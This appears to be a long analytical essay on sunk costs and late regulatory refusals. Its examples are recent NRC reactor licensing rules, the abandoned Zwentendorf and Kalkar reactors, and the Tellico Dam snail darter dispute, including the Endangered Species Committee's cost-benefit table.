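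The NRC foresaw this difficulty in 1989. It expected that companies proposing reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water would probably have to test a full-size prototype before the NRC certified their designs. The Department of Energy wanted to limit combined licences to certified designs. The NRC refused, partly because that would have forced every prototype through both steps of the old system. The rule therefore let a company seek a combined licence for a prototype, but the company still had to know in advance what it would build.

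Late review can also make a novel project worthwhile, because sometimes only building it will show whether it is dangerous. Two-step licensing may therefore be better for a new design, as long as the regulator is willing to refuse the operating licence.

The NRC is still preparing for combined licences for proven designs. In an April presentation, *Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor Deployment* (NRC, 2026), officials planned to outline categories of future applications. Later that month the agency began a four-month review to bring the certified AP1000 design into line with the reactors at Vogtle. The NRC (2026) said this was the first time it had revised a certified design using experience from building and running it. By mid-October it had updated and renewed the certification (POWER, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026). The next company to build an AP1000 can therefore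 start from a design that two American plants already use, and should need fewer amendments.

### What the recent rules changed

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to speed up licensing, and President Donald Trump did the same in a May 2025 executive order. The NRC has since changed its procedures, and some of the changes affect how much a company spends before officials decide.

In 2025 the agency extended design certifications to 40 years. This gives companies more time to reuse a settled design, but it also makes the situation in Glitzenstein's Reno example more likely, because people living near a future plant may find that the hearing on its design took place decades earlier.

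In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an optional third route to a licence, meant especially for advanced reactors. Developers can choose it instead of Part 50, which contains the two-step system, or Part 52, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Since May, the NRC has also had more freedom in how it runs the hearings it must hold even when nobody objects to a project. These hearings can now come earlier and follow fewer procedures, according to the APPA, which represents publicly owned utilities.

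Two rules followed in October. The first lets companies support their applications with data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must still identify any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). This could help with unfinished designs, because engineers could learn from a government-backed reactor before a company commits to a commercial one.

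The second rule sets schedules for contested hearings. Most should end in about a year, and the simplest in about six months. Hearings will also begin soon after the NRC accepts an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). A company that keeps building during a dispute, as the Fermi reactor's owner did, would spend less before the decision. But opponents may have to prepare their arguments before they can read the staff's full analysis.

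A larger proposal from July 2026 could increase early spending. According to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026), companies could begin building the parts of a plant that do not affect safety as soon as the NRC accepted their application for review, without waiting for a construction permit or a combined licence. The NRC had not finalised the proposal by 22 October, when it described the rule on demonstration data as its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order.

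Such work, done before the NRC had decided anything, would raise the threshold for refusing a plant. The time saved may justify this for a reactor that the NRC has already certified and others have built. Officials are more likely to have good reason to reject a new design, and starting work early on one would put more money at risk and make an early refusal harder.

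## Zwentendorf and Kalkar, two European reactors that never ran

Austria and West Germany each finished a reactor, argued about whether to start it, and never ran it. Austrian voters rejected the plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1978. At Kalkar, near the Dutch border, builders completed a fast breeder reactor in 1985, but the state of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the last permits until the project's backers gave up in 1991. Both refusals came after billions had been spent on each plant, so it matters who refused and whether they were judging safety.

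### How Zwentendorf reached the ballot

Nuclear power caused little argument in Austria when politicians chose it. The conservative People's Party decided in 1968 to build the country's first nuclear plant, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an audio guide from the House of Austrian History (hdgö) in Vienna. Chancellor Josef Klaus's government approved construction in 1969, and hdgö's *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria* notes that the national energy plan included three such plants. The owners, a group of electricity companies, broke ground on 4 April 1972, when the Social Democrat Bruno Kreisky was chancellor. The reactor took four years to build, and opposition grew from 1975, about three years in (Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *Before the referendum*).

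People asked whether Austria needed the electricity, how dangerous the reactor was and where its waste would go. In 1977 the People's Party withdrew its support for the plant it had approved.

Kreisky's party governed alone, but he first tried to win over individual People's Party members of parliament, according to hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*. He may have wanted their votes because they would have made the opposition share responsibility for starting the reactor. When he failed, he turned to a referendum, an idea from his own party's youth organisation. Large demonstrations also put pressure on him, and his government took a clear Yes for granted, according to *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*, a history by the Austrian conservation group Naturschutzbund.

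On 7 July 1978, parliament passed a law on starting the plant, and the ballot asked whether the law should take effect, according to Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group in Salzburg, states in *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* (1998) that the plant already had every permit it needed to run. If so, licensing officials had approved the plant before the public voted on it.

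### "We can't waste all that money!"

Heinz Stockinger, who wrote the PLAGE account and had helped coordinate the No campaign, recalled that slogan as the supporters' strongest argument. He was writing twenty years later, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the slogan's strength.

Taken literally, the slogan is the sunk-cost fallacy, because a Yes vote could not recover any of the money already spent. The plant had cost 8 billion schillings by the time it was finished, according to Meadows (1987), a newspaper column by the American environmental scientist Donella Meadows.

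A related but sound argument was that a finished plant may produce cheaper electricity than one not yet built. Supporters also warned of power shortages and lost jobs, which are future costs and belong in a forward-looking comparison if they are real.

The opponents seem to have argued mostly about what would happen next rather than about the construction cost. Their clearest example was waste. The government had planned to bury it in granite under the Alps, but the villages at the chosen site refused, and Austrian law did not let the government force them. Hungary, Egypt and China also refused to take it. Because the reactor had never run, it had produced no waste, so a No vote would avoid the problem entirely. Doubts about whether Austria needed the electricity were just as relevant, because a plant whose output nobody needs is worth little, however much it cost to build.

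Kreisky complicated the choice by hinting that he might resign if he lost. People's Party politicians then campaigned harder for a No vote. The trade unions and industry backed the plant, while the tabloid *Kronen Zeitung* and a few members of parliament from Kreisky's own party opposed it.

On 5 November 1978, Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf plant by about 30,000 votes, with 50.47% voting No. Turnout was 64%, so fewer than a third of registered voters had done so.

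The margin was so small that almost anything could have decided the vote. According to Meadows, Austrians still disagreed nine years later about whether Kreisky's involvement had won more votes than it lost. PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* questions the common belief that his threat helped the No side, and cites a 1980 poll that asked 1,500 Austrians how they would vote in a repeat. Polls continued to show an even split for years after Kreisky's job no longer depended on the answer, so the votes he won and lost may have roughly cancelled out. The result also does not show that voters ignored the money, because the slogan could have persuaded hundreds of thousands of people and still left the Yes side 30,000 votes short.

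### Seven years of keeping the plant ready

On 15 December 1978 parliament prohibited the production of electricity from nuclear fission. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* describes the law as forbidding steps towards new nuclear plants unless the government first consulted the public, so nuclear power could still have been allowed after a second referendum. The owners kept the plant in working order with 200 employees until 1985 and pushed for another vote. Kreisky accepted the referendum result at first, but he and the next Social Democratic government both explored starting the reactor.

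Published costs for Zwentendorf differ mainly because they cover different periods.

| Schillings | What the figure covers | Conversion often given |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 billion | Initial cost of the plant | 1.4 billion euros, adjusted for inflation |
| 8 billion | Construction up to completion in 1978 | About 1 billion dollars in 1987 |
| 14 billion | The whole project, including upkeep and liquidation | 1.02 billion euros, not adjusted for inflation |

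The conversions are misleading, since the smallest sum in schillings becomes the largest in euros. The 14 billion figure comes from *After the referendum*, on the plant's own website. If it is comparable with the 8 billion, the owners spent about 6 billion schillings after the plant was finished. Part of that was probably interest on construction loans, which they would have owed anyway. But they could have avoided the cost of keeping the plant ready by abandoning it the day after the vote.

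This may have been escalation of commitment, but it could also have been a reasonable gamble. The owners had lost by 30,000 votes and the polls remained even, so they had a fair chance of winning a second referendum if they could get one. That chance of opening a finished power station was worth some years of wages. The argument became weaker the longer they waited without a date for the vote.

In March 1985 the shareholders agreed to wind up the company quietly, and it began to sell fuel rods and parts. The fuel was not highly radioactive because the reactor had never run. Even a short test like the one Shoreham's owner carried out would have made it so. The buildings were harder to reuse, because turning them into another kind of power station would have cost nearly as much as building a new one.

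The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 ended the remaining political efforts to start Zwentendorf. Support for opening the plant fell to about 10% in polls, and Austria's constitution now prohibits starting up a nuclear power plant.

### Eighteen permits for one reactor

Kalkar's reactor, the SNR 300, was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, like the one at Fermi. The West German government paid for about half of it, and Belgium and the Netherlands contributed. The most detailed account is Marth (1992), *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. Willy Marth worked at the Karlsruhe research centre, where the breeder project began, and dedicated the book to the colleagues who had spent their careers on the breeder. His dates and figures are useful, but his opinion of the plant's opponents needs more caution.

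German law let the authorities license a reactor in stages. The first partial permit for Kalkar, in December 1972, approved the basic design and the reactor building up to ground level. The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia issued further permits as construction went on, eighteen in all according to Marth's chronology.

| Date | Main items covered by the permit |
|---|---|
| December 1972 | Basic design, reactor building up to ground level |
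| May 1974 | Rest of the steel safety shell, other main buildings |
| December 1978 | Fire-preventing gas systems, control room, some fuel handling |
| September 1982 | Reactor tank, sodium circuits, reactor protection |
| October 1985 | Small additional works |

Two permits were still missing after October 1985. One would have covered fuel storage at the plant and some remaining construction, and the other nuclear start-up and permanent operation.

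Before granting a partial permit, officials had to find that the part in question met the law's requirements. They also had to reach what German lawyers call a provisional positive overall judgement, meaning that, as far as they could tell, the whole plant could eventually be approved. Without this second requirement, a company might receive permission to build the foundations of a reactor that could never be safe.

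The overall judgement becomes harder to abandon as construction proceeds. Suppose officials approve the foundations in year one, after studying the ground closely and everything else roughly. They approve the reactor tank in year six and the cooling system in year ten. With each permit, they settle that part and repeat that the whole plant looks acceptable. In year twelve the company asks to store fuel. Officials who now want to refuse can look for a fault in the fuel store, since little else is left to examine. Otherwise they must declare that the whole plant cannot be approved, after repeatedly finding that it looked acceptable.

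Professor Steinberg, a Frankfurt lawyer, told a committee of the state parliament in October 1985 that the state had very little discretion left to refuse, because the seventeen earlier construction permits were legally binding. In the Fermi case, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission could at least insist that it had promised nothing about the operating licence. The German authority had committed itself a little further with each permit, legally as well as financially.

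New knowledge could still change an authority's overall judgement. The Constitutional Court had held in 1978 that officials must keep adjusting safety measures as science developed. An authority that wanted to withdraw its overall judgement therefore had good reason to cite something that had happened since it last gave one.

The partial permits, which resembled the staged reviews that Atomic Energy Commission staff once proposed, did hold up work in the middle of the project. The reactor tank arrived in 1976, but the company could not install it until the permit of September 1982. While the tank sat on site, damp and dust corroded its surface, and workers had to mill the damage away. The number of people working on the site fell from about 1,200 in 1976 to fewer than 400 by July 1979.

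Requiring a permit to install a part does not stop a company from buying it early. By September 1985 the manufacturers had made all the reactor's fuel, although nobody had permission to store it at Kalkar. State officials accused the company of being careless with public money because it had ordered the core and had it made before they approved it. The federal research ministry replied that it had known about this and agreed to it, and that power companies generally ordered early to save time. Ordering early does save time, but it also adds to the sunk cost before the relevant review.

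### The 1978 ruling and the decision to finish

A farmer who lived within a mile of the site had challenged the first permit, and a higher administrative court in Münster gave its decision in August 1977. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, the court thought the law was unconstitutional in so far as it allowed fast breeders, because parliament needed to set more specific rules for such a dangerous technology. It referred the question to a higher court.

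In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), decided on 8 August, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law. Parliament had already chosen to promote nuclear energy, including breeder reactors, and could let officials decide how much remaining risk was acceptable. The judges said that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident had to be. They would not replace the politicians' assessment with their own, but parliament might have a constitutional duty to reconsider if new dangers emerged.

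The judges also stressed that Kalkar was only a prototype, so building and running it did not commit Germany to using breeder reactors on a large scale. They expected that decision in the 1990s at the earliest. Their reasoning holds only if someone can still refuse large-scale use after seeing the prototype's results, and late review in general depends on the same power to refuse.

That December the federal parliament reserved the right to decide whether Kalkar could start, and set up a commission to advise it. In September 1982 the commission recommended letting the reactor start. The expected cost had risen from 3.2 billion marks in March 1978 to 5 billion in October 1980, and by the time of the commission's report it was 6.5 billion. A new government under Helmut Kohl took office in October, and in December its majority gave up parliament's right to block the start.

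By the end of September 1982, the Kalkar project had committed all 3.74 billion marks it had secured, and it still needed 2.76 billion. The question for the new government was therefore whether a working prototype was worth that further sum plus its running costs, minus whatever it would have to pay to cancel contracts. The research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, ordered a new assessment, which concluded that breeders still had long-term value and that construction was too far advanced for any option except finishing the plant or abandoning it. He chose to finish it and persuaded the electricity companies to provide much of the missing money.

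### North Rhine-Westphalia changes its mind

Construction at Kalkar formally ended in May 1985, when workers filled the reactor's main system with sodium. That month the Social Democrats won an absolute majority in North Rhine-Westphalia. Their federal party had been turning against nuclear power since losing office in 1982. Friedhelm Farthmann, who had issued about a dozen of the reactor's permits as a state minister, now led the party in the state parliament and urged people not to light "this hellfire". He said the state would, if necessary, keep litigating until the project was quietly abandoned.

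His reversal counts against the idea that officials always defend their earlier approvals. It helped that he was no longer the licensing minister. Reimut Jochimsen, who had taken over that job, was unsympathetic to nuclear power and had no series of Kalkar permits of his own to defend.

Jochimsen nevertheless signed the October 1985 permit and gave another provisional positive overall judgement. On 21 July 1986, he told a press conference that he could no longer give one. He cited similarities between Kalkar and Chernobyl, doubts about earlier calculations of the worst accident, and technical faults during testing. The state parliament had voted against the reactor four days earlier.

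The worst potential accident was a sudden surge of power in a collapsing core, which could damage the reactor vessel. Engineers call this a Bethe-Tait accident, after the two physicists who first estimated its force. In 1984 two critics of nuclear power, Donderer and Tränkle, calculated that it could release far more energy than the licensing documents assumed. Scientists at Karlsruhe answered that the high figures came from modelling errors.

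The licensing authority had already raised the critics' calculations in connection with the permit of October 1985, when Jochimsen still gave a positive judgement. The first faults were also known by then. About 200 kilograms of sodium had burned on the reactor building's roof in November 1984, and inspectors had found cracks in the storage tanks in August 1985. Chernobyl was by far the biggest new event after October 1985. There were also new faults at the reactor, where a measuring rod broke off inside the tank and moisture from the lid left deposits that made some of the control rod mechanisms stiff. These were real problems, though engineers recovered the rod within two months and set about drying the lid.

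The state's technical assessor disagreed with the minister. In August 1986 the head of the inspection body TÜV Rheinland wrote, at the request of the conservative opposition, that there was no safety reason not to start Kalkar. He called the comparison with Chernobyl superficial because the reactors worked so differently. In his opinion, only "a political decision" remained. The federal Reactor Safety Commission reached a similar conclusion in April 1987. That autumn it invited specialists from France, Britain, Japan and the United States to discuss the power surge, and found that the energy released would stay well below the 370 megajoules the plant was designed to withstand.

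Most of these experts worked in the nuclear industry or alongside it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be. The state also hired outsiders, and Marth complains that some of them had campaigned against nuclear power. It moved the analysis of the power surge from a firm that had just reached a favourable conclusion to one that needed nearly a year to learn the subject. The state might have done this because it honestly doubted the first firm's work or because it wanted delay.

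In April 1987 Jochimsen announced that he intended to refuse permission for fuel storage. The company tried to rescue that permit by moving fuel storage into the application for the final operating permit. The remaining request covered minor construction, between 1% and 2% of the plant, and officials still had not decided on it when the project ended, almost eight years after the original application.

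Marth writes that German nuclear law gave the authority practically unlimited discretion over how it reached a decision. Steinberg's opinion that it had almost no freedom left to refuse could also be true, because binding permits restricted the grounds on which the state could refuse but not how many reports it could commission first. Horst Sendler, a former president of Germany's highest administrative court, described the method as applying a law so that it could never take effect. The company could have sued the state for failing to decide, but expected the case to take two or three years.

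### The federal government gives an order

German states carry out nuclear licensing on behalf of the federal government, which can tell them how to do it. On 27 April 1988 the federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, used that power to order the state to follow his legal view of the provisional overall judgement and of the binding force of earlier permits. He also told it to accept the Reactor Safety Commission's opinion on Chernobyl and to stop commissioning reports on the subject.

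The state took him to the Constitutional Court. Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case* notes that Kalkar had been meeting its licensing requirements until Chernobyl, but the case was about who could decide, not whether the reactor was safe. On 22 May 1990 the court rejected all the state's arguments. It held that the federal government could take over the substance of the decision whenever it chose, while the state continued to deal with the company and sign the documents. The state had to obey even orders it thought unlawful, unless they demanded something utterly irresponsible.

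Töpfer's legal victory was complete, but it achieved almost nothing. His order covered the procedure but did not instruct anyone to issue a permit, and state officials could keep finding new questions that it had not covered. The reactor's supporters wanted him to assemble a technical team to supervise those officials point by point, but he never did. Marth himself conceded that a federal government can't permanently run a state's licensing office by command.

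### Why Kalkar's backers stopped paying

The finished breeder was expensive to keep idle because staff had to keep its sodium hot and moving. If the sodium had frozen or drained away, corrosion and stress might have damaged the plant in ways engineers could not reliably check. The federal research ministry provided 84 million marks for the first delay, from mid-1986 to spring 1987. From 1988, the ministry, three electricity companies and the manufacturer Siemens equally shared the waiting cost of 105 million marks a year.

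People usually put Kalkar's total cost at about 7 billion marks. The 1982 estimate for building the plant and bringing it into service was 6.5 billion, and adding the costs of the first delay and three years of waiting brings it to about 6.9 billion. The two totals are only roughly comparable, because the plant never went through its nuclear start-up and some bills were still unsettled at the end.

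The funding agreement ran out in 1991, when the government needed money for German reunification and even its own members of parliament might not have voted for more funding. One electricity company had already refused to pay for the delay. Its head, who was also president of the German nuclear industry's main association, had told his state's premier in 1988 that the reactor had no research value.

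On 20 March 1991 Riesenhuber met the companies sharing the cost. They agreed that North Rhine-Westphalia would never complete the licensing and decided to pay no more. The ministry announced the end of the project the next day and blamed the state.

If a running Kalkar had been worth the 6.5 billion marks it cost, paying 105 million a year to keep it ready would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of a licence was above 1.6% a year. (This ignores the remaining cost of finishing the plant and the effects of age.) So when its funders gave up, they must have either thought the chance was lower than that or valued the reactor at less than it cost. The second is quite plausible for a prototype meant mainly to produce knowledge. Past spending did not stop them from abandoning the plant, although the five years they waited suggest that it may have delayed them.

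### Voters, officials and safety

The Austrian voters could refuse more easily than the German officials. The voters did not have to give reasons, and no court could ask whether their vote was consistent with an earlier permit. Nobody could blame any one voter for the idle plant. Jochimsen had to justify a refusal under a law that allowed only certain grounds, and he had signed the opposite judgement nine months before. This may be why his government delayed for years and never issued a clear final refusal.

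In another respect the officials faced less pressure, because North Rhine-Westphalia had not paid for most of the plant. Its voters bore a share through federal taxes and electricity bills, but the direct losses would fall on the federal government, the Belgians and the Dutch, and private companies. At Zwentendorf, according to Meadows, the Austrian public bore the cost, so those who voted to abandon the plant had also paid for it.

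The Zwentendorf vote was about the future of nuclear power and the chancellor's career as well as the reactor's safety, so it was not a technical safety judgement. Many people voted No because they feared an accident, and some of their fears had a basis. By 1987 critics could point out that the plant stood on an earthquake fault, that floodwater had once seeped into its containment, and that mechanical faults had permanently closed two of the four German reactors with the same design. A regulator could have refused the plant on such evidence, but none did.

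Kalkar is harder to classify because the state gave technical reasons for its refusal. ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia, reports that the state cited numerous technical problems. The encyclopaedia also lists the Social Democrats' reasons for opposing nuclear power in general, including the cost of waste, falling demand for electricity, and the belief that no nuclear plant can be absolutely safe. Those objections would apply even to a reactor with no faults. Politics better explains most of what the state did, since it changed its position soon after an election and a party decision, and against its own assessor's advice.

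The experts could estimate how likely a power surge was and how much energy it would release, but under the 1978 ruling the executive had to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Chernobyl gave an elected government a fair reason to accept less of it. The state could have openly defended its refusal on that ground. It would then have had to explain why the same reactor had been acceptable in October 1985, and the federal government, which still found the risk acceptable, could have overruled it.

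## Tellico Dam, judged on its remaining costs

In January 1979 a committee of American officials worked out what Tellico Dam in Tennessee, then about 95% complete, was still worth in money. Neither the Austrian voters nor the German officials had to do this for their reactors. The committee left out the money already spent, compared the cost of finishing the dam with the benefits still to come, and voted unanimously against finishing it. Congress overruled the committee eight months later.

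### A fish in the way

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that now wants a reactor at Clinch River, began the Tellico Dam project in 1967 on a free-flowing stretch of the Little Tennessee River. The dam would have no generators of its own, so a canal would carry its water to the turbines of a neighbouring dam. TVA hoped that the reservoir would also reduce floods and attract visitors and factories. Local farmers and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose ancestors had lived in the valley, opposed the project.

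In August 1973 the biologist David Etnier discovered a three-inch fish called the snail darter in the part of the river the reservoir would flood. Nobody knew of any elsewhere. That December Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 required every federal agency to make sure that nothing it authorised, funded or carried out would threaten the survival of an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat.

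| Date | Event | Share of project complete |
|---|---|---|
| August 1973 | Etnier discovers the fish | 50% |
| November 1975 | The government lists it as endangered | 75% |
| February 1976 | Opponents sue TVA | 80% |
| January 1977 | An appeals court orders a permanent halt | 90% |

TVA maintained that the act did not apply to Tellico and kept building. It had spent more than $78 million when its opponents sued and more than $110 million by the time the case ended. Like the owner of the Fermi reactor, TVA added to the sunk cost while judges were deciding whether it could continue, and the courts let it keep building for much of that time.

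### Why the Supreme Court stopped the dam

In June 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against TVA in *TVA v. Hill*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote the majority opinion. As an appeals judge in 1960, he had accepted that the Fermi reactor's owner might end up with a "white elephant", and he was willing to accept the same outcome for TVA.

Burger reasoned that the act forbade TVA to close the dam's gates, because closing them would be an action that TVA carried out and would destroy the fish's only known habitat. Earlier laws had told agencies to protect species only as far as practicable, but Congress had dropped that qualification in 1973. Congress had also described the value of endangered species as "incalculable", so a court could not weigh it against $100 million, even if judges had the power to make such comparisons.

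TVA also pointed out that Congress had kept funding the dam. The committees that approved the money had written in their reports that the act was not meant to stop projects so far along. Burger answered that committee reports are not laws. TVA had also told the committees that its efforts to move the fish to another river were going well, so the committees may have seen no conflict between the dam and the act.

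The Court ignored both past spending and the dam's future benefits because the act gave neither any weight. The appeals court had said that losing a species harms society just as much whether a dam is 50% or 90% complete. That is true, but a dam that is 90% complete costs less to finish. The appeals court's better argument for applying the act late was that people may not see a project's effect on a species until construction is well under way.

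### Powell's dissent

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, argued that Section 7 covered only actions an agency was still deciding whether to take, and that by 1976 TVA had no reasonable choice but to finish the dam. Lower courts had already read another environmental law this way, holding that at some stage a project is too complete for a new requirement to apply.

Powell thought the majority's reading led to absurd results, such as stopping a finished dam because someone discovered a rare fish the day before the reservoir filled. A justice asked whether the act could apply even to Grand Coulee, a huge dam that had been running for decades, and the opponents' lawyer, Zygmunt Plater, said it could. Powell was sure Congress would have debated such a consequence if anyone had foreseen it. Burger replied that if Congress had wanted to cover only projects at the planning stage,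 it would have said so.

Powell's rule would have excused projects that were substantially complete when someone discovered the threat to a species. Tellico fits this rule badly, because it was only half built when Etnier found the fish and three-quarters built when the government listed the fish as endangered. The rule would also encourage an agency to build quickly and delay looking for rare species.

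He complained that the ruling would waste at least $53 million, the amount the trial court thought TVA could not recover. But that money was gone whatever the Court decided. The ruling could waste only the amount by which the dam's future benefits exceeded the cost of finishing and running it, and nobody had yet worked out reliably whether they did.

### A committee with the power to exempt

Powell expected Congress to change the act, and it did within months. The amendments of November 1978 created the Endangered Species Committee, which could exempt a project from Section 7 if five of its seven members agreed. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the committee had to find that there was no "reasonable and prudent" alternative, that the project was in the public interest, and that its benefits clearly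 outweighed those of any alternative that would save the species.

Congress gave the committee 90 days to rule on Tellico and on Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming that threatened the habitat of the whooping crane. If the committee missed the deadline, both projects would automatically be exempt. Its members were six senior federal officials and one representative of the state concerned. For Grayrocks, two states shared the seventh vote.

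On 23 January 1979 the committee showed it was not hostile to dams by unanimously exempting Grayrocks, on condition that the builders limit their water use and pay $7.5 million into a trust fund for the cranes' habitat. It then turned to Tellico, where nobody had found a way to save both the fish and the reservoir.

### The sum without the past spending

TVA had described an alternative in which it would remove the earth section of the dam, let the river run, and use the valley for farming and recreation. The committee's staff compared the two plans in a report that the Department of the Interior (1979) published with the transcript of the meeting. They converted everything into yearly amounts, for example by spreading the remaining construction costs over 50 years with interest.

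| Millions of dollars a year | Finish the dam | Develop the river |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.70 | 0 |
| Recreation | 2.50 | 3.10 |
| Flood control | 1.04 | 0 |
| Farming and forestry | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Navigation and water supply | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Total benefits** | **6.50** | **5.10** |
| Remaining construction, and running costs | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Value of the land in private use | 4.03 | 4.03 |
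| **Total costs** | **7.22** | **6.29** |
| **Net result** | **−0.72** | **−1.19** |

Finishing the dam would therefore lose $720,000 a year, even though the table leaves out everything TVA had already spent on construction. Charles Schultze, the chairman of President Jimmy Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, said, "It doesn't pay, which says something about the original design," and the audience applauded. The staff's figures support him. Spread over 50 years in the same way, the project's whole cost of $144.8 million comes to about $10 million a year, while the benefits are $6.5 million a year.

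The dam was also further from completion than "95%" suggests, because TVA still had to spend $35.2 million, almost a quarter of the total. GAO's *Costs, Alternatives, and Benefits of the Tellico Water Resources Project* (1977) had reported that $13 million to $19 million would be enough. Much of the increase was the $14.5 million added to enlarge the spillways so that the dam could survive a bigger flood.

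The result depends on whether the land is counted as a cost. TVA had bought about 38,000 acres and considered the cost sunk. Without the $4.03 million for land, finishing the dam would have gained $3.31 million a year. The staff were right to include the land, because although the purchase price was sunk, TVA could still sell the land, which the staff valued at about $40 million, and flooding the valley would permanently lose part of that value.

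The yearly cost of the land was less certain. The staff calculated it from the land's value at an interest rate of 10%, which they considered right for private investment, but used 6⅝% for the construction costs. At 6⅝%, the land would cost about $2.8 million a year, and finishing the dam would yield a net gain of roughly $500,000 a year. The Interior Department's wildlife officials, who also thought that TVA should count the land, put its cost at no more than $2.03 million a year. On their figures too, the benefits of finishing the dam would have exceeded the costs.

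Other choices by the staff favoured the dam. They accepted the highest estimates they thought reasonable for its electricity, flood control and recreation. They also put no price on the snail darter or on the roughly 280 archaeological sites in the valley, most of which the reservoir would have flooded. The conclusion that the dam did not pay was therefore reasonable, but the margin was narrower than Schultze's remark suggests.

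The refusal did not depend on the land's exact value, since both plans used the same land. The dam came out ahead of the river plan by $470,000 a year, not counting the fish or the historic sites, so it was hard to argue that its benefits "clearly" outweighed the alternative's. TVA could also sell some of the land and develop the rest. The economist Leonard Shabman tentatively estimated that a mixed plan of this kind would gain $1.09 million a year after paying for the land.

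William Willis, Tennessee's representative, thought TVA's own report had presented a reasonable alternative. TVA declined to recommend either plan. Schultze moved to deny the exemption, and all seven members voted for the motion.

A refusal also kept more options open. The staff noted that TVA could develop the river and still reconsider the reservoir later, but they expected flooding to destroy the only habitat known to suit the fish.

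### Congress finishes the dam

Supporters of the dam often stressed how much of it already existed. Earlier that month, nine members of Congress from Tennessee had sent the committee the results of a postal poll. People read in the question that the dam was 95% complete, then answered whether they wanted it finished as planned. Of the 13,046 people who replied, 82% said yes. The question left out the $35 million still to spend and the value of the land. The poll had gone to 190,000 households, so the replies may have come mostly from people with strong opinions.

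Powell had made the fullest argument about waste. He predicted that few members of Congress would defend a reading of the act that wasted $53 million and left a dam in front of an empty reservoir, as a curiosity for "incredulous tourists". The Senate's appropriations committee had argued in 1977 that Congress should pay to complete such projects so that the public could enjoy their benefits. That argument is better because it concerns the future. However, the later staff report suggested that finishing Tellico would bring benefits smaller than its costs.

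In June 1979 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee, who had signed the letter about the poll, added an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill. According to the League of Conservation Voters (1979), an environmental campaign group, the House approved the exemption by voice vote without debate, and most members did not know about it. The Senate voted to remove it on 17 July. On 2 August the House voted 258 to 156 to keep it.

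The Senate dropped its opposition to the exemption on 10 September by 48 votes to 44, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Endangered Species* (1979). The exemption freed Tellico from every other federal law as well as the Endangered Species Act. Carter's administration opposed it, but on 25 September he signed the bill that contained it, the U.S. Congress' *Energy and Water Development Appropriation Act, 1980* (1979). The act funded federal energy and water projects across the country, so a veto would have delayed many projects besides Tellico.

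The sunk-cost effect may have helped the exemption pass, but Tennessee's politicians had other reasons to want it. Their voters would get the reservoir, while taxpayers across the country would bear much of the remaining cost and give up the value of the land. A politician in that position would want the dam even if nobody had spent anything on it yet. Local jobs were a weaker reason, because TVA expected the river plan to create slightly more jobs than the reservoir after 25 years (8,695 against 8,235), though with lower total wages.

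The Supreme Court and the committee each had to apply a legal test, and both refused the dam, but Congress had no test to apply. A law can stop officials from giving weight to past spending, but legislators can change it when they dislike the result. They are most likely to do so when an expensive project stands unused in one of their districts.

TVA closed the gates on 29 November 1979. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and in 2022 the government removed the fish from its list of protected species. The dam therefore did less harm than expected. But this does not make finishing it a better investment, because the staff had given the fish no value in their figures.

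The committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", still exists. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (July 2026) reported that the committee had recently overruled the act's protections again.

### No irreversible commitments during a review

Congress also used the 1978 amendments to try to prevent another Tellico. Section 7(d) bars an agency, and any company that needs its permit or licence, from making an irreversible commitment of resources that would rule out a reasonable alternative. The ban starts when the agency begins consulting the government's wildlife experts about a project, and lasts while they study whether the project threatens a protected species.

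A commitment breaks the ban only if nobody can undo it and it rules out an alternative that would protect the species, so spending money is not enough by itself. Buying land in the valley would probably have been allowed, since TVA could sell it again. TVA would have found it much harder to defend the earth dam that blocked a channel of the river and kept snail darters from swimming upstream to spawn. An agency that breaks the ban can also lose its chance of an exemption, because applicants must show that they have obeyed it.

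The courts have enforced the ban unevenly. In *North Slope Borough v. Andrus* (1980), the D.C. Circuit let the government sell oil leases off Alaska before it had determined the danger to bowhead whales. The judges reasoned that officials could still refuse permission to explore or drill. Like the Supreme Court's reasoning about the Fermi reactor in 1961, this relies on officials being willing to refuse later, when companies have spent more.

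The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has been stricter. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a case about oil leases in two Montana forests, it held that obeying the ban did not excuse the government from completing a full review before selling the leases. In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1994), it treated timber sales as irreversible commitments. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Houston* (1998), it upheld the cancellation of long-term water contracts that the government had renewed with California irrigation districts before finishing its review.

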